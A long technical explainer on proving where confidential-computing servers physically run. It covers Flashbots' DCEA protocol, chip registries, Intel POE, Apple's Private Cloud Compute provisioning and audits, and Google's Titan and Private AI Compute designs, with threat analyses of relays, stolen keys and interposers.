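In October 2025, Rezabek and colleagues published a defensive protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which produces evidence they call Proof of Cloud. Most of the team works at Flashbots, a company that builds blockchain systems on TEEs.

The protocol is strongest on bare metal, where somebody rents a whole physical server and installs their own hypervisor:

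1. The provider signs a certificate for the endorsement key of the server's TPM, which vouches that the TPM is in its data center.
2. The server starts its hypervisor through Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), a processor feature that measures software as it launches. TXT adds hashes of the hypervisor and of a virtual TPM program to registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
3. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the new key, which ties it to the provider's certificate.
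4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its TDX report.
5. The verifier sends a random number and receives the TDX report and the virtual TPM's signed registers. It checks both certificate chains, the random number and the key hash, then compares the TPM registers with those in the TDX report.

The comparison in the last step works because the two sets of registers record the same start-up process.

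| Virtual TPM registers | What they record | TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtual firmware | MRTD | Launch digest |
| 1 and 7 | Firmware settings | RTMR 0 | None |
| 2 to 5 | Operating-system kernel and start-up options | RTMR 1 | None |
| 8 to 15 | Applications | RTMR 2 | None |

The values do not always match directly, so software inside the virtual machine may have to rebuild them from the TPM's event log. Google's first register also needs special handling because its contents are non-standard (Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*).

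### Why a relay fails

Matching registers do not prove that the evidence came from one machine. When a machine loads a piece of software with hash *m*, a TPM register changes from *R* to

*R*′ = *H*(*R* ‖ *m*).

Two servers that load identical software in the same order end with identical register values. Comparing these values exposes an attacker whose home server runs different software, but not one who copies the software exactly.

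The key hash is meant to catch a careful copier who forwards TPM requests from his home server to a rented one. The rented server signs with its own virtual TPM key, which does not match the hash in the home server's TDX report. He could try to make the hashes agree by connecting the home virtual machine to the rented server's virtual TPM from the start, but he would have to change the rented server's hypervisor to accept outside requests. That would change registers 17 and 18 and disable the key.

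The defense therefore depends on the approved hypervisor serving only virtual machines on its own server. Somebody has to review that software before approving its hash, so Rezabek and colleagues want the hypervisor and firmware to be open source. The verifier also needs the approved register values. According to *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), nobody has built the infrastructure to distribute and maintain such values at scale, although TPMs have shipped in large numbers since 2006.

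In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) mention timing limits as a further defense, because a long relay adds delay. But in the tests of DCEA, a physical TPM took about half a second to sign and that time varied, so a limit would probably catch only slow relays.

In a managed cloud the customer rents only a virtual machine, and the provider runs both the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The verifier has to trust the provider to run them honestly, so the evidence is weaker.

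### The prototype and the proof

The team built its prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of the five providers it compared that offered TDX in both the managed and the bare-metal setting. The team ran each operation 500 times.

| Operation | Faster configuration | Slower configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the TPM registers | 0.3 s (virtual TPM) | 0.55 s (physical TPM) |
| Producing a TDX report | 0.05 s (Google virtual machine) | 1.1 s (the team's own bare-metal server) |
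| Comparing the registers | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| **Sum** | **0.55 s** | **1.85 s** |

Rezabek and colleagues report an overhead of about 0.6 seconds, which matches the faster column. The slower column is closer to the bare-metal setting, where the protocol gives its best protection. Either delay is tolerable if the verifier checks once per connection. The server can also produce the TPM signature and the TDX report in parallel.

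The formal claim is that an attacker who controls all the host software cannot distinguish DCEA running on ordinary TDX from an ideal TEE that truthfully reports its location in the cloud. The proof covers attackers who choose at the outset which parties to corrupt. It assumes that the provider issues certificates correctly, that nobody tampers with the chips, that nobody compromised the machine before delivery, and that nobody can forge a hardware signature.

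That last assumption excludes an attacker who has stolen an attestation key from his own server, as in TEE.fail. He can forge a TDX report with any register values and any key hash. He could probably make it agree with the TPM of a server he rents from the provider, and the five steps would accept the pair. To stop him, the verifier must check that the TPM and the processor whose key signed the report are in the same server. A TDX report carries a unique hardware identifier, so a provider that records which identifier goes with which TPM could supply that check.

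DCEA does not yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures a virtual machine only at launch and has no equivalent of the registers that record later measurements. Arm's design has suitable registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commodity hardware that implements it. AWS did not offer TDX. Azure places an extra layer of Microsoft software between the hypervisor and the customer's system, and that layer's measurements cover different components, so a verifier cannot match them directly.

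### Registries of chip identities

A simpler method is to list the processors a provider owns. Intel gives each TDX server a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) and includes it in the certificate behind the server's attestation reports. A verifier can extract the PPID and look it up in the provider's list.

Google now runs such a list for TDX. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry with a file for each host, which gives its zone and the time when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also writes a hash of the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance number into a field of the TDX report. A customer who knows those values can confirm that the report belongs to that virtual machine.

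Flashbots has added the lookup to its verification software, which can now check with a single web request whether a report comes from a Google host. Flashbots would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt, but chose Google's because it was available immediately. Flashbots' own protocol, DCEA, is more thorough than checking a list, but was still a prototype at the time.

A registry defends against keys stolen from second-hand servers. Intel signs the certificate that contains the PPID, so the attacker cannot change the identity that goes with the key, and the lookup fails. But an attacker who steals a key from a server in the registry can forge reports from anywhere until the provider removes the entry.

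The registry does not verify the hypervisor. A malicious administrator could run altered host software on a listed server and attack the virtual machine through side channels. DCEA's measured start, however, would reveal the change. A public list also discloses which provider owns each machine. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof to show that a virtual machine's hardware is on an approved list without revealing the provider.

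### Statements signed by the operator

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) replaces the list with a signed statement for each machine. The operator collects the server's Platform Instance Identity (PIID), and someone the verifier trusts signs a statement that the machine with this PIID belongs to a named owner. The verifier accepts the owner's name if the PIID in the statement matches the one in the machine's attestation evidence. Unlike Google's registry, this format is open to any hosting company.

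*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026 draft) specifies the format, and Intel has released open-source tools that create and check the statements. The draft leaves each verifier to decide whose signatures to accept, and it has no built-in way to revoke a single statement. Statements made with Intel's tool last five years by default, though the draft recommends shorter periods.

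When a server changes hands, the operator can factory-reset it, which gives it a new PIID and makes old statements useless. That protects an honest seller, but a thief has no reason to reset the machine.

Microsoft and Amazon already sign evidence of this kind in their own formats. On Azure, the virtual TPM's key has a certificate that chains to a Microsoft root, and Amazon signs the attestation document for its Nitro enclaves. These signatures are useful to a customer of one cloud, but a verifier that deals with several clouds has to handle a different format for each.

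### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, an industry group, has also adopted the idea and its name. It maintains a shared database of cloud hardware so that verifiers need not rely on each provider's own list. The *Proof of Cloud Website* lists as members Phala Network and Secret Network, the blockchain whose master key the TEE.fail researchers obtained.

Members register machines in a scripted ceremony. In December 2025, zkVerify (2025) described one in which participants sent random challenges to the machines, verified the TDX reports as they arrived, and compared hashes of the results. It expected a sixth machine within weeks, so the registry was then tiny compared with a hyperscaler's fleet. iExec, another company in the field, says several independent members must approve each machine.

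Outside witnesses make it harder for a single provider to add a false entry, but they see the machine only during the ceremony. The two listed members also run networks that depend on confidential computing, so they benefit if the registry admits enough machines.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The provider, through a TPM certificate | Prototype |
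| Google's host registry | Google | In use for TDX |
| POE | The operator or someone acting for it | Draft format, with tools |
| Alliance registry | Several companies together | A handful of machines as of December 2025 |

### Is the provider a disinterested party?

All four methods rely on the provider to guard the server. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a disinterested third party, because a physical attack on its own customers would cost it far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. Let *G* be the gain from an attack, *L* the loss if it became public, and *p* the probability that it would. A provider that cares only about money is deterred if

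*pL* > *G*.

For a hyperscaler, *L* is very large. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware verification before moving to Apple, argued that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". But a passive interposer leaves little trace, so *p* may be small if few people know about it. If *L* were $10 billion and *p* 1 percent, the threat of exposure would deter only attacks worth less than $100 million. A small hosting company has much less to lose, but the POE format treats its signature the same as a hyperscaler's.

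The argument also assumes that the company makes the decision. A technician who accepts a bribe keeps the money while the employer bears most of the loss, so reputation protects customers from employees only if it leads the company to supervise them well. A government order can remove the company's choice, and a secret order can also spare it much of the damage to its reputation. A provider also has a stake in the result when it competes with the customer, or when the check is meant to reveal what the provider itself is doing.

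Spreading work across several providers reduces dependence on any one of them only for some purposes. If three companies run the same program and one result differs, the customer knows that something is wrong. But if all three hold the same secret, an attacker needs to compromise only one. The Ritual engineer concludes that a confidential network with many operators has to split its secrets among them, which makes the network slower and more expensive.

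### Misissued certificates and moved hardware

None of these methods measures how well the provider guards the building. The certificate or list entry records that the provider once accepted the machine, and it stays valid even if guards stop checking badges or a technician opens the case. The table shows what would happen in five cases, based on how the checks work rather than on experiments.

| What goes wrong | Certified TPM only | Processor list only | TPM and processor recorded as a pair |
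|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker steals a key from an unlisted server | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
| Provider certifies an attacker's TPM by mistake | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Thief moves a certified TPM to his own server | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Attacker steals a key from a listed server | Probably passes | Passes | Also needs signatures from that server's TPM |
| Thief takes the whole server | Passes | Passes | Passes |

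A misissued certificate is dangerous because all the later evidence is genuine. The attacker's server starts the approved software, its registers match the expected values, and its keys are properly bound to one another. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public log of virtual TPM keys, which would expose two virtual machines sharing a key. The log would expose a misissued certificate with a unique key only if the provider compared the log with its inventory.

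Moving a TPM has the same effect. A thief who plugs a removable TPM into his own server of the same model can start the approved software and create a fresh virtual TPM key, and the provider's certificate for the TPM remains valid. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that nobody tampers with the TPM. Checking a record that pairs each TPM with a processor would reveal the theft, but the record needs updating whenever a technician replaces either part.

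If the whole server leaves the building, the pair remains intact. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call Proof of Cloud a point-in-time snapshot and note that a removed machine keeps passing until its statement expires or the provider updates its inventory. With a five-year statement, a server stolen at a random moment would pass for an average of two and a half years if nobody noticed. Bronk and colleagues suggest that an issuer give each fleet or batch its own signing authority so it can cancel the whole group at once, but someone still has to notice that a server is gone.

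Shorter-lived statements help only if the provider checks the server before renewing them. Each day, the provider could sign new statements only for servers that are still in their assigned racks and still qualify for the certificate that admits them to the fleet. A stolen or opened server would then lose its proof of location within a day. Rezabek and colleagues suggest something similar for servers on a customer's own premises, where an outside authority could combine attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. Google's registry could publish the date of each server's last physical inspection next to the provisioning time it already gives, though customers would still have to trust Google about the date.

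## Apple's Private Cloud Compute from manufacture to certificate

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server fleet that handles requests to Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, when they are too demanding for the user's device. It combines most of the practices described so far: a component inventory, board images, seals, a tamper switch, and a certificate that a server gets only after inspection. Apple also controls more of the system than an operator that buys its servers, because it designs the processor, the server, the operating system, and the phones and computers that connect to it.

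Intel and AMD leave interposers outside their threat models, but the threat model in Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, includes an attacker with physical access to a node and enough skill to defeat some of its hardware protections and read data while the node processes it. Apple tries to make tampering with many servers expensive and easy to notice, and to prevent anyone who tampers with a few from choosing whose data they get. It does not claim that its hardware will withstand such an attacker.

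### From the factory to the first request

The sequence below is based on Apple's announcement, which covers the hardware process in one paragraph, and on the accounting firm EY's SOC 3 reports, public summaries of its audits that add detail about the last stage. Apple's Security Guide, a technical manual for outside researchers, also has a chapter called Hardware Integrity. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a revised contents page that describes the chapter as follows: "Hardware used for PCC is subject to rigorous security processes."

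1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of the node's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. Apple seals the server and activates its tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data center, staff check it again before they allow it into the provisioning process.
4. Several Apple teams compare data about the server from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process.
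5. Apple issues a certificate for the node's keys.
6. A user's device checks the certificate and encrypts its request to that node's public key. If the certificate is not valid, the device sends nothing.

The inventory and images record the hardware before shipping, so a later comparison could reveal changes made in transit, but not changes made before Apple took the images. Comparing independent sources makes forgery harder because an attacker who alters the factory's record also has to alter the others. Apple does not name the sources or the observer in the announcement. It also does not say whether staff take new images on arrival or what happens to a certified node if its tamper switch trips.

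The certificate covers keys derived from a secret inside the Secure Enclave, the security processor built into Apple's chips. Apple says nobody can copy or extract the keys that decrypt requests. Platform certificates depend on a TPM, which a thief may be able to move to another board. A PCC node avoids this weakness because the chip that holds its identity also processes the data.

Apple's Mac chips have their memory in the same package as the processor. If the PCC chips do too, the server has no memory socket for an interposer, so an attacker would have to work on the package itself.

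### The provisioning ceremony

Apple issues certificates in a provisioning ceremony, a scripted procedure in which several parties witness the checks and the signing. The description that Apple supplied for EY's June 2026 report explains why the ceremony needs so many controls: a certificate authority, the system that signs certificates, is only as trustworthy as the requests it receives. The ceremony runs as follows:

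1. Members of three separate Apple teams form a quorum. Apple cannot issue certificates without all three teams.
2. They confirm that they are using an approved version of the ceremony toolkit, a program that automates most of the steps.
3. The toolkit runs five checks on each node. It also asks each node for measurements of its running software and compares them with the approved values in a public log.
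4. The toolkit prepares a signing request for each node that passes all five checks. A node that fails one gets no certificate.
5. The certificate authority signs the requests. It is offline, and its keys sit in hardware security modules.
6. The team confirms that these modules have not signed any certificates outside a ceremony.

The checks must establish that the node is genuine, untampered Apple silicon, that its configuration follows Apple's published policies, and that it arrived in the state in which it left the factory. Apple also requires a chain of custody throughout the hardware's life, but its public description focuses on the ceremony and does not cover repairs or disposal in comparable detail.

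Keeping the certificate authority offline stops a remote attacker from requesting a signature. The quorum stops a single dishonest employee from certifying a machine. The check for signatures made outside the ceremony would detect whether someone with access to the signing modules had used them at another time. A counter inside each module that rises with every signature could provide this check.

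One ceremony may cover thousands of nodes, so even rare errors will produce failures. Suppose each of the five checks wrongly rejects one good node in 1,000. The chance that a good node fails at least one check is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5 percent,

so a ceremony for 5,000 nodes would reject about 25 good ones. The toolkit can repeat one check on one node, which lets the team examine those cases without running everything again.

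The toolkit can also print the web addresses it queries and the full responses, so a witness can repeat a check by hand. Without this feature, the three teams could do little more than watch one program print "pass". The quorum still protects the signing step better than the records behind it, because the witnesses read the same records as the toolkit and all three teams would see any false record entered earlier.

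### The 2025 and 2026 audits

Apple lists four SOC 3 reports on PCC provisioning. It issues one each quarter, and each covers the previous 12 months, so any control failure should fall within the periods of four successive reports. The table compares the earliest listed report, from EY, with the latest.

| | Period ending July 2025 | Period ending April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of period | July 31, 2024 | May 1, 2025 |
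| EY signed | February 4, 2026 | June 25, 2026 |
| Delay after the period ended | 188 days | 56 days |
| What EY undertook to judge | Apple management's assertion about its controls | The controls themselves |
| Checks per node | Five | Five |
| Teams in the quorum | Three | Three |
| Outside data-center companies | Digital Realty, Equinix, NEXTDC | The same |
| EY's conclusion | Controls were effective | Controls were effective |

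The change in what EY undertook to judge probably makes little practical difference, because in both reports EY describes testing whether the controls worked, and its concluding sentence is the same apart from the dates. The shorter delay is more useful to a reader, because a report published six months after its period ends describes a fleet that may have changed considerably.

The two periods overlap by three months, so together they cover 21 months. The process Apple describes hardly changed during that time. The 2026 report covers more kinds of user device, including the Apple Watch and the Vision Pro headset, but it has the same ceremony, the same three outside companies and the same stated limits.

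### What the audit leaves out

Apple runs PCC in its own data centers and in shared facilities. In the shared facilities, it relies on the operators, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, for guards, doors and cameras. EY states that it did not evaluate whether these companies had the controls that Apple assumes or whether those controls worked. Apple obtains and reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year.

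Apple expects the three companies to:

- have an authorized person approve each individual's access
- remove access within 24 hours after someone deactivates an employee's or vendor's record
- review access rights every quarter
- use electronic locks at the entrances to server areas
- record those entrances on camera and keep the images for 90 days

The 90-day limit on camera footage could matter in an investigation. If an operator inspects a node once a year and finds that somebody has opened it, the footage would still exist in only about a quarter of cases (90 / 365), assuming the opening was equally likely on any day. A tamper switch that reports the opening at once would help, but Apple would have to respond before the footage was deleted.

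EY's opinion also offers the least assurance against the attacker in Apple's threat model. Both reports list "persistent attackers with the resources to use advanced technical means" among the inherent limitations of security controls, along with component design flaws and vendor failures. The wording is identical in both and is probably standard audit language, so it does not mean that EY found a weakness. But the opinion is not evidence that a well-resourced attacker would fail.

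Under the SOC 3 format, EY reports its conclusion but not the tests it ran, how many nodes or ceremonies it sampled, or any exceptions it found. EY also gives no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity program or the integrity of Apple's AI services.

EY allows only Apple, members of Apple's Security Research Device Program and Apple for Enterprise customers to rely on the report. Anyone else has to accept terms that forbid relying on it and release EY from claims. An ordinary iPhone owner, whose data the process protects, can therefore read the report but has no recourse if it is wrong.

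### Target diffusion

Apple expects that some tampering may escape inspection. To limit the damage, it uses target diffusion, a way of routing requests that prevents an attacker from sending a chosen person's data to a particular node. It works in four steps:

1. The user's device obtains single-use credentials through blind signatures, a method in which Apple signs a token without seeing its contents. Apple can later confirm that it signed the token but cannot match it to the user who requested it.
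2. The device sends its traffic through a relay that another company operates. The relay can see the device's internet address but cannot read the request, and Apple's servers receive the request without the address.
3. Apple's load balancer, which distributes work across the fleet, learns only what it needs to select the right AI model. It offers the device a small group of nodes that are likely to be free.
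4. The device checks the nodes and encrypts the request so that only this group can read it.

Suppose the fleet has *N* nodes, an attacker has altered *c* of them, and the load balancer spreads requests evenly. The attacker then receives a fraction *c*/*N* of all requests. The chance that he receives at least one of a particular person's *q* requests is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *c*/*N*)^*q*.

Someone who sends ten requests a day sends 3,650 a year. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 nodes, an attacker who has altered one node has about a 31 percent chance of receiving at least one of them. The attacker cannot choose which requests arrive, and the routing data does not identify their sender.

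An attacker would have to alter half the fleet to have a 50 percent chance of receiving a specific request. Target diffusion therefore makes inspection more effective, even when each inspection is unreliable. The table is based on only a 1 percent chance that Apple discovers any one altered node.

| Altered nodes out of 10,000 | Share of requests the attacker receives | Chance that Apple finds at least one altered node |
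|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 percent | 1 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent | 63 percent |
| 1,000 | 10 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 5,000 | 50 percent | Practically certain |

These figures assume that Apple's chances of finding each altered node are independent, which would not be true of an implant built into a whole production run. Target diffusion also does little against an attacker who is content to read random people's requests, since one altered node is enough for that.

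An attacker who controlled both the load balancer and an altered node could send far more traffic to that node, but could not do so for only one person, because the load balancer cannot identify who sent a request. Apple says the load balancer's choices are open to statistical auditing, which should expose a node that is chosen too often.

The scheme depends on the relay company not sharing users' internet addresses with Apple, and it cannot remove identifying details from the request. For example, a node has to decrypt an email to summarize it, and the email may contain the user's name.

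Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found another way to link requests. Each device holds a long-lived token that proves it may use PCC and exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens. In Privacy Pass, the published design that Apple's system resembles, every token contains a random number. Apple instead calculates the number in each one-time token as

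nonce = *H*(long-lived token ‖ salt),

where *H* is a hash function and the salt is a value stored with the one-time token. Anyone who has the long-lived token, the salt and the one-time token can confirm that they belong together, and can therefore tell which requests came from the same device. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple reduces the risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request.

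Target diffusion is meant to limit the harm from a compromised node. In the example, an attacker with 100 altered nodes would receive about 1 percent of each person's requests and could group those that share a long-lived token. If one request contained the sender's name, the attacker could link that name to the rest of the group. The attacker still could not choose a victim in advance, so the flaw weakens target diffusion but does not defeat it.

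### Extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple began running PCC outside its own fleet of Apple-designed servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how some new Apple Intelligence features, including those that need complex reasoning or software tools, run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. The models behind these features use technology from Google's Gemini family.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists the hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA also identifies the GPUs as Blackwell with confidential computing. Apple's Secure Enclave is not involved in attesting these servers, so Apple had to replace the hardware identity its original process depends on.

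| | Apple silicon nodes | Google Cloud nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware identity | Secure Enclave | Intel, NVIDIA and Google components |
| Hardware record | Factory inventory and images, then five checks | Append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the PCC fleet |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| Where the nodes are | Apple's data centers and shared facilities | Google Cloud |
| SOC 3 coverage | Yes, to April 30, 2026 | Not in the report to April 30, 2026 |

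Apple can add entries to the ledger, but nobody can remove or alter one without detection. Apple does not describe the ledger's structure in the announcement. Logs of this kind often use a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. Anyone who holds that final hash can check that an entry is in the list by using one hash from each level of the tree. For 10,000 servers, the check takes 14 hashes, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384.

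A ledger helps against substitution because a server that Apple never recorded will have no entry. Google also cannot secretly rewrite a recorded server's history. Like a component record, however, the ledger would not reveal an interposer in a correctly listed server.

The ledger's value also depends on who checks it and when. Apple does not say whether users' devices consult the ledger or only its own systems do. Nor does it say whether Apple staff inspect the servers or base the entries on data from Google. InfoQ (2026) states that Apple independently tracks "every physical component". Apple's own description is narrower. It covers all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet but does not specify how much detail each entry contains.

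The second measure is meant to prevent forged attestation. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple bases its software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who extracts an Intel attestation key from a server, as in the TEE.fail attack, can forge a TDX report. But if the check also requires evidence from Google's Titan chip, the attacker needs a way to produce that too. Apple does not say which roots it uses for which component, so this pairing is only an example.

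Two roots do not help against an interposer that only reads a genuine server's memory traffic, because both would correctly report the approved software. They could still make the published attacks harder, since those also required control of the host software. Apple says it treats everything from the firmware through the host operating system to the applications as part of what users must trust, subject to its transparency rules. Google says the two companies built an open-source host stack for this purpose. A server running an altered version of that software should fail attestation, so an attacker would need a flaw in the approved version as well as an interposer.

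Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. This protects them from an attacker who sends malicious requests to the AI software, but it may not protect them from an interposer, because a confidential virtual machine still stores data in memory outside the processor.

When Apple announced the extension, it said that the Google nodes would reach the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview period, but it did not list the protections that would arrive late. It promised more detail at the Confidential Computing Summit later that month and an update to the Security Guide later in the year. Converge Digest lists verifiable hardware inventories and multiple roots of trust among the expansion's supply-chain controls, which matches Apple's description. No topic on the contents page that ConductAtlas recorded mentions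 Google Cloud.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* criticizes Apple for repeating its original privacy promise before the new servers had all the protections, which is a fair objection to the timing. The post also argues that Apple's system shares a stack with Meta's Private Processing, in which auditors had found serious flaws. That comparison is too broad, because the Meta service described earlier ran on AMD processors and Apple's Google nodes use Intel's. The post's point about reproducible builds applies to both systems. A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the program that the company runs, and outsiders cannot do this for PCC.

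### What outsiders can check

Apple gives researchers more access to PCC's software than to its hardware. It publishes a hash of every production release in a public log and promises to release the software within 90 days or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. Researchers can run that software in the Virtual Research Environment, which simulates a PCC node on a Mac. For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple promises to publish binaries and give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. Apple doesn't offer researchers a physical server to take apart in either announcement.

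| Claim | What an outsider can examine | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes run published software | The log, the software images and the simulated node | That the hardware reports its software correctly |
| Devices send data only to approved nodes | The software on a phone or Mac | That later updates keep the same checks |
| Apple certifies only nodes that pass | EY's opinion | The records behind the checks and the tests EY ran |
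| Apple images, seals and monitors its servers | Apple's description | Whether these steps would catch an implant |
| Requests cannot be aimed at a chosen node | The tokens and traffic on a user's own device | That the relay company and Apple do not share data |
| Apple tracks Google's hardware | Apple's description | The accuracy of the ledger and how Apple uses it |

Dittmar and colleagues tested several of these claims by reverse-engineering the compiled PCC software on iOS and macOS. They confirmed that devices use Apple's published protocol and that the system's answers did not depend on earlier requests, as one would expect if nodes delete user data. This is useful evidence about the device side, but a node that kept data without using it in later answers would look the same from outside.

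They also altered the tokens on their own devices to see what Apple's servers would accept:

- One-time tokens from another Mac worked with the original Mac's long-lived token, although Apple's documentation says that the system checks that the two match.
- A one-time token worked between two and five times.
- A node accepted a long-lived token after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros, although the check appears in Apple's published source code.

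None of these faults exposes another person's request, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token to use the service. They matter because the running system did not match the published code. Apple had released source code that contained the signature check, yet the servers behaved as if it was switched off, so someone who reviewed only the source would have wrongly concluded that the check was active.

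Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in PCC for which Apple paid its discoverer, Drinor Selmanaj, $150,000. The flaw was a path traversal, in which a crafted file path leads a program to write outside its intended folder. According to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026), Selmanaj exploited an error in a start-up check to write files with the highest system privileges, then diverted data linked to AI requests to his own machine. Hardware inspection would not have prevented this, because the fault lay in Apple's own software. The case supports Apple's decision to open that software to researchers, since an outsider found the flaw and reported it.

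Even if the software had no flaws, users would still have to infer what it does with their data, because attestation only identifies the program on a server. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested this with a model of Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses PCC to authenticate photographs. They built two versions of a photo-processing program and approved both in a simulated transparency log. One version only processed the photograph. The other also kept a gradient, a set of numbers that a machine-learning system uses to adjust itself.

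The client accepted both programs, and they returned identical files for each of 27 photographs. Yet the gradient was enough to reconstruct almost perfectly the small, 64-by-64-pixel version of each image that the learning step had used. With three color values per pixel and four bytes per value, that version takes up 64 × 64 × 3 × 4 = 49,152 bytes, which matches the roughly 48 kilobytes that the program kept.

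Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this, and they did not test Apple's servers. Their experiment also assumes that the dishonest program is already in the log. In PCC, Apple would have to publish that program, and a researcher could discover what it did. Researchers are more likely to miss it when the programs lack the labels that help people read them and cannot be rebuilt from source.

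The hardware process has no equivalent of the software log. After each ceremony, Apple could add a hash of every new node certificate to a public, append-only list. Users' devices could then refuse any node whose certificate was missing from the list. The list would not show whether a node contained an implant, but Apple, or anyone who gained control of its signing keys, would have to leave a public record of every machine they certified.

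## What Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon disclose

Apple describes a series of physical steps for its own servers, starting with images taken at the factory and ending with a witnessed ceremony. Google and Meta run similar AI services that are supposed to keep user data from their own staff, but they publish much more about chips and software than about how people handle the servers.

Some of the companies' statements name a part, a check and what happens if the check fails, so someone with access could test them. Others are general assurances that an outsider cannot test, such as Meta's reference to "industry standard physical security controls".

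### Google's Titan chip

Google calls the security hardware in its servers Titanium. It last updated its public description of Titanium in September 2024, a year before the memory-bus attacks. Google lists dishonest technicians and contractors among the threats, and these people have a legitimate reason to open machines for repairs.

Titan, a security chip on the motherboard, sits between the flash memory that holds the start-up firmware and the components that load it, including the processor and the BMC. A machine joins the fleet as follows:

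1. Titan checks the firmware's signature and measures the code.
2. Titan and the machine's other roots of trust report these measurements, along with their hardware identities, to the control plane, the central system that manages the fleet.
3. The control plane compares the report with the hardware and software the machine is supposed to have.
4. If they don't match, the control plane keeps the machine out of production.

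Google says that if somebody in a warehouse replaced a server's flash chip with one that holds malicious firmware, Titan would withhold the credentials it stores and report the altered code, and the control plane would then block the server.

Google acknowledges that an attacker can tamper with the slow connection between any board-mounted security chip and the flash memory. Its remedy is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust built into the processor package, where it is much harder for an attacker to reach. Google likewise treats the chip package as the boundary of trust for the whole server and distrusts every connector, circuit board and cable outside it. The memory-bus attacks support that view, but Intel or AMD, not Google, decides how to protect a confidential virtual machine's data once it leaves the package for memory.

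Google also pairs the attacks open to a dishonest technician with defenses:

| Attack | Google's stated defense |
|---|---|
| Steal a drive | Encrypt the data, and never store the keys permanently on the machine that holds the drive |
| Freeze a memory module and read it elsewhere | Encrypt the memory of confidential virtual machines |
| Plug in a malicious device | Leave unneeded connectors off the board, and restrict which memory a device can reach |
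| Use a debugging port | Leave the port off the board, and have Caliptra measure and report the debug settings |
| Tap a network cable | Encrypt the traffic |
| Replace a firmware chip | Have Titan report the change and the control plane block the machine |

The list's memory entry covers only the cold-boot attack, and no entry covers a device that monitors a memory module while the server runs. Google does discuss interposers on PCIe, the connection used for expansion cards, and is adding encryption there.

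Google defines the attested identities of chips and peripherals much more clearly than the origin of its hardware. It says that its custom motherboards "provide hardware provenance", meaning evidence of where the hardware came from, but does not say who compiles that evidence, what it includes or whether customers can see it.

Google briefly mentions signals for bus connector "intrusion" and "extrusion", the closest thing to a tamper switch in its disclosures. They are presumably triggered when someone inserts or removes a part. If memory sockets are among these connectors, the signals would detect an attacker removing a module to fit an interposer, which a lid sensor cannot distinguish from any other repair. Google says its board designs help it deploy such mechanisms, but does not say which connectors have them or what happens when one triggers.

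Google also mentions metal detectors that catch people carrying drives out of its data centers. These would be less useful against a bus attack, because the attacker needs to bring a device in and may take out only a key, a short string of digits. Google appears to adjust its protections to the quality of the site. In what it calls "lower assurance edge data centers", it encrypts memory even on machines that do not use confidential computing.

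### Private AI Compute and its outside review

Private AI Compute is Google's counterpart to Apple's PCC. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed it for Google, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), explain how the phone decides which server to trust:

1. The phone's software contains a public key, and the phone encrypts its request so that only a system able to use the matching private key can read it.
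2. The private key stays in Keystore, an internal Google service, which decrypts data only for a front-end server that presents a signed token.
3. Borg Prime, the system that assigns all tasks in Google's network, issues that token only after checking the front-end server's attestation.
4. The front-end server passes the request to an orchestration server, which chooses a machine with Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Another server filters the answer before it goes back to the phone.

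Unlike WhatsApp users' phones, the phone in this design never checks an attestation report itself. A forged AMD report is therefore less useful to an outsider, who would have to get it past Google's internal systems, which can also compare a machine with Google's own records. But users have to rely on Borg Prime. Anderson and colleagues describe how Google could abuse it by issuing a token to an altered front-end server that copies user data. The only remaining protection would be the relay that hides users' internet addresses, which makes it harder to target one person.

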